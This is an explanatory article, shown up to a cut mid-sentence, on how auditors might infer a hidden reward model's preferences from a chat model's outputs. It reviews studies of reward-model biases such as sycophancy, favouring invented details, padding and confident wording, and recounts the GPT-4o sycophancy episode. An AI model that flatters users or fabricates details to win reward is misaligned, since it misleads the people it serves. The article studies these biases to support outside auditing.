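# Inferring a reward model's preferences from the outputs of the model it trained

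## What is a reward model, and what would it mean to infer one from outputs?

A reward model is a model trained to take a prompt and a response and return one number rating how good the response is. Companies use reward models to train chat models. The chat model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training then updates the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The company then releases the chat model but almost always keeps the reward model private.

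A reward model's "preferences" are just the kinds of response it scores above others. Many are intended, such as favouring correct answers over wrong ones, but others are accidents of the training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five of these accidental preferences: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy). The question is whether someone who can read only the chat model's answers can work out what the reward model favoured.

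People outside an AI company have a practical reason to care what its reward model favours. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names a new reward signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as one likely cause. The company's own tests had looked good, but an outsider who knew what the new signal favoured would at least have known what to test for.

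### The training sequence

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. The resulting model can reproduce many facts but is bad at conversation. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about John McCain, the calendar of 2009 and the governor of Florida.

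The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate good responses to example prompts. People wrote most of the early examples, but many newer ones come from other models. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later recipes, used about 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, a later and fully open recipe, used about a million, which Lambert describes as mainly synthetic, with GPT-4o among the sources. This matters when inferring a reward model's preferences from outputs, because a model can pick up another model's mannerisms during SFT, before any training on rewards.

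Then the developers build the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how this was done for InstructGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise choices. The researchers removed the last layer of the SFT model and trained what remained to output a single number for each pair of prompt and response.

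To turn choices into numbers they needed a rule connecting the two, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about a 73% chance that the labeller picks A. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of zero gives an even chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible. It minimises a penalty, the negative logarithm of the chance the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B, so the less likely choice changes the scores more.

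The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 73%. In statistical terms, pairwise data can identify only reward differences (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, 2026). Because labellers compare responses to the same prompt, the developers could also add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction, so a score of 4 on one question and 2 on another does not mean that the first answer was better.

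The last step is reinforcement learning. The chat model, now called the policy (the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt), writes responses to a fresh set of prompts. The reward model scores them and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Left alone, this process tends to run off into strange text that happens to score highly, so developers add a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood just before this stage began. The policy is trying to maximise

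average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. If the reference policy gave a certain answer one time in five and the new policy gives it three times in five, that answer has become three times as likely, and the logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. With β set at 0.5, the answer needs about 0.55 points of extra reward to offset the penalty for this shift. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference policy to increase its reward.

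The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the finished policy's behavior comes from the reward and some is left over from the reference policy. The outputs aren't labelled by source, which complicates an auditor's work.

### Many graders at once

Current practice is messier than this textbook version with one reward model and one policy. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three kinds of reward now in use. The first is human feedback, as above. The second is the verifiable reward, where a program checks a maths answer against a known solution or runs some code. The third is the rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model uses to judge each response. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the rubric reward as a weighted sum of the scores for each criterion.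 For example, if each criterion is scored 0 or 1, a rubric that gives accuracy a weight of 3 and brevity a weight of 1 would award 3 points to a long, correct answer and 1 point to a short, wrong one.

Developers combine these methods. The report on the Chinese model *GLM-5* (2026) describes a hybrid of fixed rules, learned scorers and language-model judges, chosen because each has different strengths and weaknesses. Rules are precise but cover little. Learned scorers are efficient, but the policy can more easily exploit them through superficial patterns. Judges are harder to exploit in this way but give noisier scores. The GLM-5 team also used responses by expert human writers as style references, because training on model-written text alone was leading to verbose and formulaic prose. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar mix for another recent model: rule-based checkers for logic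 and code, model-based verifiers for science, a judge that estimates a response's chance of beating a fixed reference answer, and a rubric grader for research reports.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs further from the textbook method by dropping the conventional reward model. For tasks that no program can check, its developers use rubric-guided data and have the network being trained also act as the judge, so there is no separate reward model for an auditor to inspect. They also apply different explicit length penalties in different reasoning modes, so the length of the model's reasoning reflects a setting the developers chose as well as any grader's preference. They produced the final model by distillation rather than directly by reinforcement learning. They first trained more than ten specialist models, each with its own rewards, and then trained a single student to match the specialists'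 output probabilities. Lambert reports the same kind of final stage for Kimi K3, with nine specialists, and for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten, but adds that labs are far from unanimous about it.

The "reward" of such a model is at best the combined effect of every grader, each with its own weight, on the kinds of prompts where each applied. According to OpenAI, the new user-feedback signal in the GPT-4o episode sometimes favoured agreeable answers, and the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. From outside, a grader that rewards flattery looks the same as one that has stopped penalising it. An outsider could therefore have correctly inferred that training came to favour flattery without knowing how each grader contributed.

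### Four things an auditor might be after

"Inferring the reward" can mean at least four things, some harder than others. Suppose a chat model answers most factual questions with a bulleted list.

The most modest goal is to describe the policy's habits. For example, an auditor could collect a thousand answers and report the share that contain lists. The result is a fact about the policy alone, so it stays true whatever happened in training.

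A harder target is the set of features that the reward favoured. Saying that the reward favoured lists means that the policy would have ended up writing fewer lists if the same starting model had been trained with a reward that ignored formatting. Counting lists does not establish this causal claim. The model may have copied its lists from the SFT examples and been trained with a reward that neither favoured nor penalised them. The reward may even have mildly discouraged lists but been outweighed by the drift penalty. Counting can also miss a feature that the reward favoured, either because the policy never happened to produce it during training or because another grader cancelled out the reward's effect.

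OpenAI faced this problem with its own models when they began often using goblins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant for one optional personality, but the staff needed the reward scores to identify that cause. They also found goblins in the SFT data.

An auditor can also try to infer how the reward would rank new responses, by predicting which of two unscored answers would score higher. This requires more than a list of favoured features. If the reward favours both accuracy and length, the auditor also needs to know how it weighs a short correct answer against a long one with a mistake, and that weighting may differ between a medical question and a request for a poem.

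Some idea of the difficulty comes from a team that had the reward models in hand. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, working at OpenAI, searched for written rubrics that would lead a language-model judge to agree with a reward model's choices. For a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary users, the rubrics reached about 76% agreement on pairs held back from the search, where coin-flipping would get 50%. That was with as many reward scores as they wanted. (A second learned scorer might well imitate the ranking more closely, but then the auditor has a good predictor and still no description of what it favours, so the order of difficulty is only rough.)

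The hardest target to infer is the score function itself, meaning the gaps between scores, since any constant added to them is arbitrary. The gaps carry information that a ranking discards. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 3.0, 2.9 and 0, and another scores the same answers 3.0, 0.1 and 0. Both rank the answers identically, but policies trained against them will differ, because the first gives nearly the same reward for the top two answers while the second gives much more for the best one. Anyone who wanted to rerun the training, or to predict how far it would push a habit, would need the gaps. An exact formula connects a perfectly trained policy to its reward, but only under important conditions.

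### What the auditor can get hold of

How far up this list an auditor can climb depends on access. The literature on auditing sorts access into broad classes. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, separate black-box access (query the system, observe what comes back) from white-box access (weights, activations and gradients, the machinery inside) and from what they call outside-the-box access, meaning the training data, code, documentation and internal test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) draws the lines a little differently and counts the training procedure and source code as white-box, so the label alone does not tell a reader what an auditor saw. For the purpose of inferring a reward, a finer division is more useful:

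- Outputs only. The auditor sends prompts and reads responses, and sees no weights, probabilities, training data or reward scores. Sending the same prompt many times gives a fair estimate of how often the model says yes or no, but a long answer will almost never come back word for word, so its probability stays out of reach.
- Token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next one. Where the auditor can obtain those numbers for a chosen text, multiplying them along a response gives the probability of the whole response, including responses the model would rarely write on its own.
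- Outputs of the reference policy. The auditor can put the same prompts to the model as it stood before reinforcement learning and compare. With a model distilled from ten specialists it is not obvious which earlier version deserves the name.
- Queries to the reward model. The auditor submits a prompt and a response and gets the score back. Nathan Lambert asked OpenAI, Anthropic and their peers to offer researchers exactly this in 2023, in Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, where he described the reward model as the one piece of the RLHF pipeline that outsiders had never been able to examine in any substantive way.
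- Weights and training records. The auditor can inspect the policy's internals and read what the developers did: the SFT examples, the graders and their weights, the scores logged during training, the intermediate versions of the model.

The items on this list are not strictly ordered from less access to more. A company could let an auditor query the reward model but refuse to share token probabilities. A developer that publishes a model's weights also makes its token probabilities available, but may keep every training record private. Most people who study a commercial chat model from outside have only the first item on the list.

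## Which biases do reward models show when they can be tested directly?

Anyone who can query a reward model can test it for a bias by writing two versions of an answer that differ in one feature and comparing the scores. Researchers have done this with many reward models with public weights, and OpenAI has published a study of its private ones. An auditor who sees only a chat model's outputs cannot run this test, but the results give a fair idea of the biases that auditor would have to infer.

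### Changing one feature at a time

In ordinary data, long answers often score higher than short ones, but they also tend to contain more information, so the scores alone don't show whether the reward model favours length itself. To separate such features, researchers use counterfactual pairs, which are two responses that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature.

Bharadwaj and colleagues built such pairs for each of their five features, from length to sycophancy, using 100 questions per feature. For jargon, for example, they had a language model rewrite an answer to add jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because a language model that adds jargon also tidies the prose a little, and both rewrites had been tidied in the same way. Four reward models scored each pair, and three people also judged it. The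 reward models were all built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama models and trained on the same public preference data, released by the AI developer Skywork.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance, but only about 15% for lists. The models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time, but people mostly preferred it too, so it's hard to call this a bias, at least for the one-sentence questions in the test.

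Sycophancy gave an odder result. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, or slightly less, yet disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs. Two judges can each choose flattery half the time and choose it in different places. An auditor who checked only the overall rate would conclude that the reward model had learned human taste, and would then get many individual cases wrong. (Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each human verdict rests on three votes.)

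In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected answers that had a formatting feature, removed the feature, and recorded which version seven automatic judges preferred. They used 200 pairs for each feature. The judges were GPT-4 Turbo and six open models of various designs. An indifferent judge would choose the version with the feature about 50% of the time.

| Feature | Lowest rate among the judges | Highest rate | Judges above 50% |
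|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 37.5% | 99.25% | 6 of 7 |
| Lists | 50% | 93.5% | 6 of 7 |
| Links | 27% | 87.25% | 6 of 7 |
| Emojis | 15% | 97.25% | 4 of 7 |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 80.5% | 4 of 7 |
| Affirmative phrases | 21% | 88.75% | 3 of 7 |

Bold text was the most widely shared preference, with five of the seven judges choosing it at least 89% of the time. The judges disagreed sharply about emojis, so assuming that an unseen reward model favored them would have been right for about half of these judges.

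One of the seven, OffsetBias, is a version of another, FsfairX, that its developers retrained to reduce several biases, not including formatting. After the retraining, the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### How little data it takes

A reward model can learn a formatting bias from a small fraction of its training data. Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It scored the list version of an answer higher 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the list version was always the preferred answer. The rate rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, adding such pairs at 0.7% of the data raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs at most.

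Reward models can also learn biases from data in which nobody planted biased pairs. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response had list formatting, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. Yet the trained reward models favoured jargon far more than people did. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and winning was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for the people who judged the same pairs. The reward models therefore turned weak patterns in the data into strong preferences, some of which conflicted with people's.

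Reward models also learn prejudices from their training labels. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained standard reward models on preference labels with a gender bias, and the models largely reproduced it.

If a few hundred preference pairs can determine whether a reward model scores lists higher, an outsider can't tell whether a company's model has this bias just from knowing roughly how the company collects its preference data.

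### Length can point both ways

The best-known bias in reward models is a preference for longer answers, and it has partly reversed in newer models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Four are recent and near the top of the public rankings, with three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth dates from 2023 and uses an older language model called DeBERTa.

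One test used a set of grade-school maths questions, each with three generated answers: a correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). The test measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. A model whose scores are unaffected by padding should do equally well with either version of the correct answer.

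The DeBERTa model picked the concise correct answer 49.5% of the time, which is about chance, and the padded one 83.7% of the time. Its scores here favored long answers and barely tracked correctness. All four newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded. The Allen Institute's model fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, and Skywork's larger model based on Alibaba's Qwen fell from 84.9% to 71.0%. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection by the developers, who had curated their data to remove a bias toward length and ended up with models that sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

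Yet the same four models generally give higher scores to longer responses. On RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models, the rank correlation between length and reward was between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer models and 0.61 for DeBERTa. This is probably because longer responses in a broad collection are often more complete, so length partly tracks quality. An auditor who had only the correlation would report that these models favour length, and a developer who padded maths answers because of that report would get lower scores.

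### Confidence, agreement, order and style

Fein and colleagues ran four more tests on the same five models.

The first test, for overconfidence, added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer and left the rest unchanged. When a correct answer had this hedge, the reward models chose it over an incorrect one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. They also mostly preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged one, although a wrong answer is better hedged. Skywork's Llama-based model chose the hedged version of a wrong maths answer only 0.7% of the time.

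One test for sycophancy added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model got right without it. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. DeBERTa did worst, at 63%, but the Allen Institute's model reached 58%, so even a recent model can be sycophantic.

When a question listed several possible answers, the four newer models were also more accurate if the correct one came first than if it came last, while DeBERTa showed the opposite bias.

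Finally, the researchers tested whether the reward models favored the writing style of particular chat models. They measured how probable each of 4,800 responses was according to ten chat models. If Llama assigns a response a much higher probability than the other models do, the response is in some sense written in Llama's style. They then checked whether such responses got higher or lower rewards. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular chat models. This bias would be awkward for an auditor to report, because it is hard to point to what makes a text sound like Qwen, for example.

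### What a simple correction removes

In the same study, the researchers tried to remove each bias with a linear algebra operation. A reward model converts a response into a long list of numbers, called its internal state, and calculates the score from that list. For padding, the researchers took the difference between the average internal state for padded answers and the average for concise answers. This difference is a direction that roughly represents padding. For each new response, they then deleted the part of the internal state along this direction before calculating the score.

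The correction worked well for length and hedging. The Allen Institute's model rose from 56.2% to 75.5% on padded correct answers, and the average penalty for hedging a correct answer dropped from 22.6 points to about zero. The correction also reduced the order effect in several models, but not all. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly with the length correction, from 70.1% to 69.3%, and did not change with the hedging correction.

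The correction failed for sycophancy. On one benchmark, it cut how often Skywork's larger Qwen-based model accepted a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also cut how often the model accepted a correct suggestion after getting the question wrong on its own, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The reward model apparently represents "agrees with the user" and "is probably right" in overlapping ways, perhaps because users are often right. Similarly, Fein and colleagues expect the preference for particular models' styles to be hard to correct with a simple fix, because style is hard to separate from content.

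As a rough rule, an outsider can guess more safely that a reward model favors sycophancy than that it favors padding or penalizes hedging. Sycophancy is harder to remove. A developer can easily remove the other two biases, so whether a given reward model has either one depends on whether its developer tried.

### Searching for biases nobody has listed

Everything so far starts from a list of suspects. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, built a search that needs no list. It goes like this:

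1. Choose a topic, such as requests for opinions on politicians, and generate many user prompts on it. Sample answers from six open chat models and score them with the reward model.
2. Show a language model several answers to the same prompt with their scores, and ask for features that separate the high scorers from the low. The instructions never mention reward-model bias, because the language model might then recite biases it had read about.
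3. For each proposed feature, have a language model add it to existing answers with as few other edits as possible. Measure how much the reward changes, and ask a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which version is better.
4. Keep the features that the reward model likes most and the judge likes least. Ask for variations on them and test again, for up to five rounds.
5. Check the survivors on fresh prompts, using rewriters from three different companies in case one rewriter's habits had produced the effect.

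A direct test of Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2, found 17 candidate biases across 20 topics. Ten of these held up on unseen prompts.

The strangest bias, and one a person would be unlikely to think of testing, was a preference for three spaces between words. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the language model proposed "minor spelling or typographical errors" as a feature. These errors lowered the reward by an average of 0.40. A variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing between words, raised it by 0.91 and led to triple spaces, which raised it by 0.41.

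A more worrying bias appeared on questions about events that never happened. In the search, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with made-up quotations from named officials. The researchers then tested for a broader bias towards answers that give plausible false details about the event. Such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the answers containing them only 15.6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to a 93% chance that a labeller would pick the answer with the invented details.

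Wang and colleagues also found that a preference can depend on the topic. Adding a list changed Skywork-V2-8B's reward by only 0.02 over a broad mix of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. An auditor describing a reward model's preference for lists would therefore have to say which prompts it applies to.

To estimate what the search misses, the researchers planted biases by adding a fixed bonus to the scores of answers with one of three features (an opening such as "Sure", section headers, or lists). They also added random noise to the scores, then checked whether step 2 proposed the right feature. It often did, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The feature's frequency mattered more, and the search did best when a fair share of the sampled answers had the feature and a fair share did not. The exact rates are imprecise because the researchers ran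 only ten trials per setting.

Normal answers almost never contain triple spaces. The search found the reward model's preference for them only by starting from a typo, mutating it into triple spaces, and then testing those on the reward model. The outputs of a policy that never writes triple spaces would not reveal this preference.

### Writing the reward model out as a rubric

OpenAI's ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization) is designed to describe a reward model fully rather than list its faults. It is the rubric search that produced the 76% agreement figure in the previous section. A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics, and ARGO measures how closely the judge matches the reward model when using each one. Reinforcement learning then trains the rubric writer towards the rubrics that matched best, and the instructions for the next batch include feedback on earlier attempts.

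Sodhi and colleagues applied this to reward models for two groups of raters. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. In the rubric for A, relevance and concrete deliverables ranked above accuracy, and such deliverables were "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". The rubric also included a preference for accepting the user's premise and for a confident tone, and a possible penalty for refusing to guess. The rubric for B penalised invented specifics and menus of options, and favoured refusals of under 60 words. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, so the contrast doesn't come from the raters alone.

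ARGO also produced a rubric for a reward model that rates web pages. The rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography. In one example, the reward model preferred the better-looking of two pages even though that page's buttons were broken.

For Population A, the team also trained rubrics directly on the users' choices, without using the reward model. These reached about 64% accuracy, compared with about 76% for rubrics trained on the reward model's labels. The team's explanation is that the reward model smooths out noise in individual human choices. But if both figures measure agreement with the reward model, which is how the post defines accuracy, some gap is inevitable, because only the second set of rubrics was trained to match it. The comparison is still useful to an outsider who can collect human preferences but not reward scores, because it suggests that human preferences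 are only a rough guide to a reward model, even one trained on those same preferences.

ARGO has a weakness as a bias detector because it grades each rubric as a whole. A rubric can succeed because of some of its lines even if another line isn't true of the reward model.

### Plausible explanations often fail

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model pairs of responses, told it which one in each pair the reward model had scored higher, and had it propose reasons. They then tested each reason separately by editing both responses. If the reward model favours friendly framing, for example, adding it to the losing response should raise that response's score, and removing it from the winner should lower the winner's score.

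They tried this on three reward models with 300 pairs of responses for each. When GPT-4o proposed the reasons, between 35% and 38% passed in both directions. The researchers then trained smaller explainers on which reasons had passed and which had failed. The best of these reached 48%, so even an explainer with practice on the reward model's own feedback was wrong, or at least unconfirmed, more than half the time. (Some failures may come from clumsy rewriting.)

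The same explainer's reasons were enough to predict which response the reward model had preferred about 92% of the time. The gap between 92% and 48% shows why explanations that merely fit the data call for caution. A reason can predict the preferred response because it correlates with whatever actually changed the score. An outputs-only auditor can collect many such reasons but cannot run the test that rules them out.

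From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, one of the three reward models, He and colleagues inferred six suspect preferences: padding, polished or prestigious wording, repeating the user's details back, adding related topics, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. The last may be compatible with the dislike of hedging in the Fein study, because "80–90% confidence" sounds much more expert than "I'm not entirely sure".

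### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that a reward model keeps some of the biases of the language model it is built from, so some of its preferences come from neither the labellers nor the developers.

In exhaustive token search, a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This covers every possible one-token answer, so the results don't depend on which answers happen to be sampled. In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one gave them to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

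The 2026 study extended this to ten leading reward models and 54 wordings of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead. The researchers classified the answers using psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value, agency (success, freedom, ability) and communion (love, family, friendship). On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33. Over the full word lists, the difference was medium-sized, so the two families differ on average but overlap considerably.

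The bias existed before reward model training. The original Llama and Gemma models, both the pretrained and chat versions, show the same split in the probabilities they give to these words.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In their runs, it took 100,000 pairs or more to mostly close the gap, and a Qwen-based model still differed from the other two after 100,000. The gap was still striking between another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, which were trained on over 630,000 pairs with a method that preserves more of the base model.

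Companies sometimes disclose which base model they used, which gives outsiders a hint about the reward model's values. But the policy is often trained from the same base model. If a chat model talks about freedom more than love, the reward model may have favoured that, or the policy may already have had that tendency before it was trained on the reward.

### Which biases could an auditor guess?

A few biases are so common that an auditor could list them without reading any outputs. All five models that Fein's team tested prefer confident wording, as do RM-Mistral-7B and OpenAI's Population A model. Six of Zhang's seven judges preferred bold text, as did Skywork-V2-8B. In the only study here that directly tested giving in to a user's wrong answer, all five models favored it. Longer responses also tend to score higher in ordinary data, though much of that may be due to quality.

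Other preferences vary between reward models. Padding, emojis and exclamation marks raise scores from some models and lower them from others. Skywork-V2-8B gives lower scores for both emojis and exclamation marks. Whether a reward model favors agency or communion depends on its base model. Some preferences are too strange to guess in advance, such as the one involving triple spaces or the reward for creature words behind OpenAI's goblins.

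The evidence for even the common biases is weaker than you would expect from the number of studies. Almost all of the studies use Skywork's data or models, and most of the reward models are built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen or Mistral. When several of them show the same bias, it may be because they share training data or a base model. The private reward models behind commercial chatbots could have different biases, and the studies include only OpenAI's.

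If an auditor reads a thousand outputs and reports that the reward model favoured confident answers with bold text, the report is probably right, but it is weak evidence that the auditor's method works, because someone who had read none of the outputs could have reported the same thing. The evidence is stronger if the method finds a preference that differs between reward models, or correctly identifies the direction of a preference that could have gone either way.

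## What could a policy's outputs reveal about its reward in principle?

In an idealised version of RLHF, an exact formula connects the finished policy to its reward. Someone who knew how probable each response was before and after training could calculate how the reward scored those responses relative to each other. An auditor who sees only outputs knows far less, but the ideal case sets an upper limit on what they could learn about the reward. If two rewards would produce exactly the same policy, prompting the policy cannot distinguish them.

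The technical term here is identifiability: whether the available evidence, even in unlimited quantity, singles out one reward function or leaves several possible.

### The best policy under a drift penalty

The ideal case assumes that training succeeds completely, so that no other policy has a higher average reward after subtracting the drift penalty.

To see what the best policy looks like, take a single prompt and suppose the trainer shifts a tiny amount of probability from response A to response B. The average reward changes in proportion to the difference between their scores. The penalty changes in proportion to β times the difference between their log ratios, where a response's log ratio is the natural logarithm of its policy probability divided by its reference probability. If the policy is already the best possible, no such shift can improve it, so the two changes must cancel for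 every pair of responses. This means that reward − β × log ratio is the same number for every response to the prompt. Solving for the policy gives

policy probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

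The formula is older than chat models, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a new use for it by solving for the reward instead:

reward / β = log(policy probability / reference probability) + log Z

"Direct Preference Optimization" used this relationship between policy and reward to train a policy directly on labellers' choices, without a separate reward model. Log Z doesn't matter for this training because it cancels from the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. But an auditor calculating the reward from a finished policy can't work out log Z, because it depends on the rewards being calculated, so one unknown constant remains for each prompt.

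### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and β is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Policy probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The numbers in the fourth column add up to 2.793, which is Z, and dividing each of them by Z gives the policy's probabilities. An auditor who has both sets of probabilities can calculate the log ratios, which rise by 1 from A to B and by 1 from B to C, as the rewards do. Each reward is higher than its log ratio by log Z, or 1.027, which the auditor doesn't know.

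A drop in a response's frequency doesn't show that its reward was below average. Response B's reward of 1 is above the average of 0.7 for the reference policy's responses, yet training made B slightly rarer. A response becomes more common only if its reward exceeds β × log Z, and a high-scoring competitor like C raises that threshold.

### What the auditor has to know already

If the rewards in the example were 0, 2 and 4 and β were 2, the policy would be the same. The auditor can recover only reward divided by β, so a strong preference with a heavy drift penalty looks the same as a weak preference with a light one. This matters little when the auditor is studying one model, because the ranking of responses and the relative sizes of the gaps don't depend on β. But it makes companies hard to compare. If one company's policy moved twice as far towards flattery as another's, its reward may have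 favoured flattery twice as strongly, or its developers may have set β half as high.

Not knowing the reference policy is much worse. An auditor who has only the finished policy might assume that all responses started out equally likely. In the example, this gives reward gaps of about 0.49 and 0.59 instead of 1 and 1. The ranking is still right, but only because β happens to be low enough. With β at 4, the policy would have stayed so close to the reference that A remained the most common response, and the auditor would have ranked the three in reverse order. With no reward at all, the policy would be the same as the reference, and the auditor would still infer that A's reward exceeds C's by log(0.5 / 0.2), or 0.92.

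*GARDO* (2025), which studies reward training for image generators, states the general rule that the ratio between two samples' probabilities reflects the reward alone only if the reference model gave both samples the same probability.

Methods from outside language modelling can bring in the equal-start assumption unnoticed. Many assume that the agent is rewarded for spreading its choices widely (an entropy bonus), whereas RLHF penalises drift from the reference model (a KL penalty). *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) explains that a KL penalty equals an entropy bonus plus a term for each response's probability under the reference. If the reference is uniform, that term is constant and makes no difference. Otherwise, a method built for the entropy bonus returns reward + β × log(reference probability), so habits the model had before training look like preferences of the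 reward.

Even with two sets of probabilities, the calculation produces an implied reward whether or not training used one. Christian and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, any language model can be treated as the result of training any other on some implied reward. They calculated the implied reward for turning Google's Gemma 2 2B into Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, although nobody made Llama that way, using a version of the log ratio that gives more weight to common tokens. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" ranked highest and "Love" second from bottom, just above a piece of formatting code. Similarly, if an auditor's "before" model predates supervised fine-tuning, the calculation will count everything the policy learned by imitation as reward.

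### Comparisons within a prompt and between prompts

Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change labellers' comparisons, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the best policy either. An auditor therefore can't tell from the policy's outputs whether the reward model scores answers to gardening questions higher than answers to tax questions.

In principle, a policy's outputs can reveal the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and how that difference changes from one prompt to another. An auditor needs the second comparison to study sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) distinguish sycophancy from ordinary mistakes, which a model also makes when the user has given no opinion. To tell the two apart from outputs alone, an auditor has to ask the same question with and without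 the user's opinion.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the only possible answers are "Canberra" and "Sydney". The figures in the table are invented. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of "Sydney" answers to "Canberra" answers.

| Prompt | "Sydney" in the reference | "Sydney" in the policy | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 10% | 5% | −0.75 |
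| Question plus "I think it's Sydney" | 30% | 50% | +0.85 |

With only two possible answers, the shift in log-odds equals the reward gap between them, divided by β. On the plain question, the reward for "Sydney" was 0.75β lower than for "Canberra". When the user suggested Sydney, it was 0.85β higher. The user's opinion moved the reward gap by about 1.6β in favour of the wrong answer. Each shift compares answers to a single prompt, so the unknown constants cancel before the auditor compares the two prompts.

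The same method could in principle show that a reward favours lists more in how-to guides than elsewhere, as Skywork-V2-8B does.

### From probabilities to samples

An outputs-only auditor has no probabilities for long answers, but can count how often answers have some feature, such as a list, in samples from the policy and from the reference. In the ideal case the two frequencies are related by

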